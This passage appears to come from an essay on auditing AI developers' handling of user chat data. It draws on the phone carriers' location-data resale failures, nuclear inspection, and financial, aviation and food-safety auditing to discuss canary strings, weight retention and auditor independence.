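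Asking customers is also less useful when auditing AI developers. A carrier's customers could have told an auditor whether they had agreed to the use of their data, but a user who opted out of AI training can confirm only that choice, not whether the developer trained on their chats anyway. The closest substitute is planting canaries, which are unique strings placed in chats to test whether a model later reproduces them.

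Stopping misuse also costs an AI developer more than it costs a carrier. Once Verizon cut Securus off, Securus could get no new locations, but a chatbot keeps using what it learned in training. To be confident of removing the effect of the four jobs, the invented developer would have to go back to the weights it saved before the first job and repeat all the later training without them. It would have to do the same for any other model that had learned from the chatbot's output. This expense gives a developer a reason not to search thoroughly for misuse.

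### What is easier to check

The carriers' location programmes involved dozens of companies, whereas an AI developer may own the chat database, the training software and the model. An auditor could then trace a chat from storage through training under one contract, but a developer that owns all three can also alter all the records.

Training also leaves much more to inspect than a location lookup does, and the evidence is comparable to what nuclear inspectors use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material from production to use and also takes environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared activity. The agency's monitoring uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. For a chatbot, job and storage records would correspond to the tracking records, and canary tests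 to the environmental samples. Canary tests are probably weaker evidence than environmental samples, since ordinary data cleaning can remove a canary even when no one is trying to hide anything.

An auditor can also retest a chatbot years later if the developer keeps its weights, whereas nobody can rerun a location lookup from 2016 to find out why Securus made it. A test invented in 2028 could reveal something that the tests of 2026 missed. The audit contract should therefore require the developer to keep the weights and the hashes of the training files after retiring the model.

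Remote attestation could add a signed record of which program a job had run, and a mistaken label wouldn't affect that record. It would have been less useful for checking the carriers, because even perfect evidence about the software that sent a location request wouldn't have shown what the recipient did with the location it received.

### Whether resale was the real cause

AI developers could reasonably object to the whole comparison, because the carriers' failure may be a lesson about data brokers that has little to do with training. The carriers sold locations through middlemen to outside firms, for those firms' own purposes, and lost control of what happened to the data. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data, and a chat that stays inside the company can't be resold.

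But OpenAI does send some chats to service providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label or rate examples. These firms have confidentiality and security obligations, much as the aggregators did. Unlike the aggregators' customers, they are supposed to be doing OpenAI's work, and OpenAI says that it monitors and logs all access to user content. If annotators read chats only through OpenAI's software, OpenAI has a record that the annotators didn't write, which is better evidence than Verizon had about consent. But if OpenAI sends them files, its log may end at the transfer. An auditor should find out which method OpenAI uses and whether the annotation firms may hire subcontractors, since that could recreate the carriers' chain.

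Plug-ins and connected apps resemble the carriers' programmes more closely, because the outside company receives data for its own service. In July 2026 Anthropic updated its privacy policy with details about what it shares when a user connects such an app. The earlier version said that users were giving information "directly to the third party and not Anthropic", under the third party's privacy policy.

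If the user connects an app in the developer's own interface, the app's owner can't falsely claim that the user consented. Verizon's later text-message scheme had the same advantage. However, the user consents only once, while an assistant carrying out a long task may decide many times what to send to the app. Someone who connects a calendar app to book a doctor's appointment may not expect the app to receive the reason for the visit. If the app does receive it, the developer may be unable to tell whether the app's owner passes it on, as MicroBilt did with locations. So for connected apps, the resale objection counts against the developers.

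Data also comes back from these apps. Anthropic says the data it may use for training excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless that content is "directly copied" into the conversation. If Claude quotes two pages of a user's file in a reply, it isn't obvious whether those pages count as directly copied. An auditor could put a canary in a file, ask Claude to quote it, and have Anthropic trace both the file and the reply.

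A business may use a developer's model through a cloud company that runs the model and keeps its own logs. Ansari treats the developer who trains a model and the deployer who runs it as separate potential adversaries. An auditor should do the same, because the developer's promise may not bind the cloud company. Ansari also discusses proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers. A cloud company's record of the engineer's four jobs would be useful evidence from outside the developer, though less useful if the cloud company had invested in the developer.

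Much of the risk at an AI developer is internal, and the objection is correct on that point. Resale kept Verizon from seeing what Securus did with a location, but it doesn't explain why Verizon accepted a matching record as evidence that a customer had agreed. The auditor in the invented case made the same mistake with jobs that never left the company, and had less excuse because the files that would have exposed the error were on the developer's own machines.

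### What audits in other industries add

Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditing with financial auditing, aviation, food and product safety, and penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its systems. They don't discuss phone carriers, but several of their lessons apply.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when they check their own work. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was auditing arrangements it had helped to design. Aegis had a milder conflict, since it vetted companies for Verizon and then monitored them. To report Securus, it would have had to question a company it had helped to approve. An AI developer should likewise avoid hiring the same firm to design its opt-out controls and audit them.

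The American aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Internal surveys found that 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator felt undue pressure from management. An engineer who approves training jobs for a manager with a release deadline could feel the same pressure.

Food safety offers a more encouraging model. Farmers test raw milk, factories test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples, so one test may catch contamination that another misses. Aegis also made several checks, but most relied on records from the same companies. An auditor checking how a developer uses chats could examine the database export, the training job and the finished model, using evidence from a different source each time.

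Formal AI audits are still rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals and that over half of the documents specified no explicit role for the auditor. It concluded that these audits were closer to evaluations than to formal audits. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specific training.

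Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor largely takes the company's word and would probably miss the engineer's four jobs. The second level might cost $1 million or more and includes samples of training logs and some of the training data. If that auditor opened the output of ten of the 40 jobs at random, they would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, though with only 40 jobs it would make more sense to open them all.
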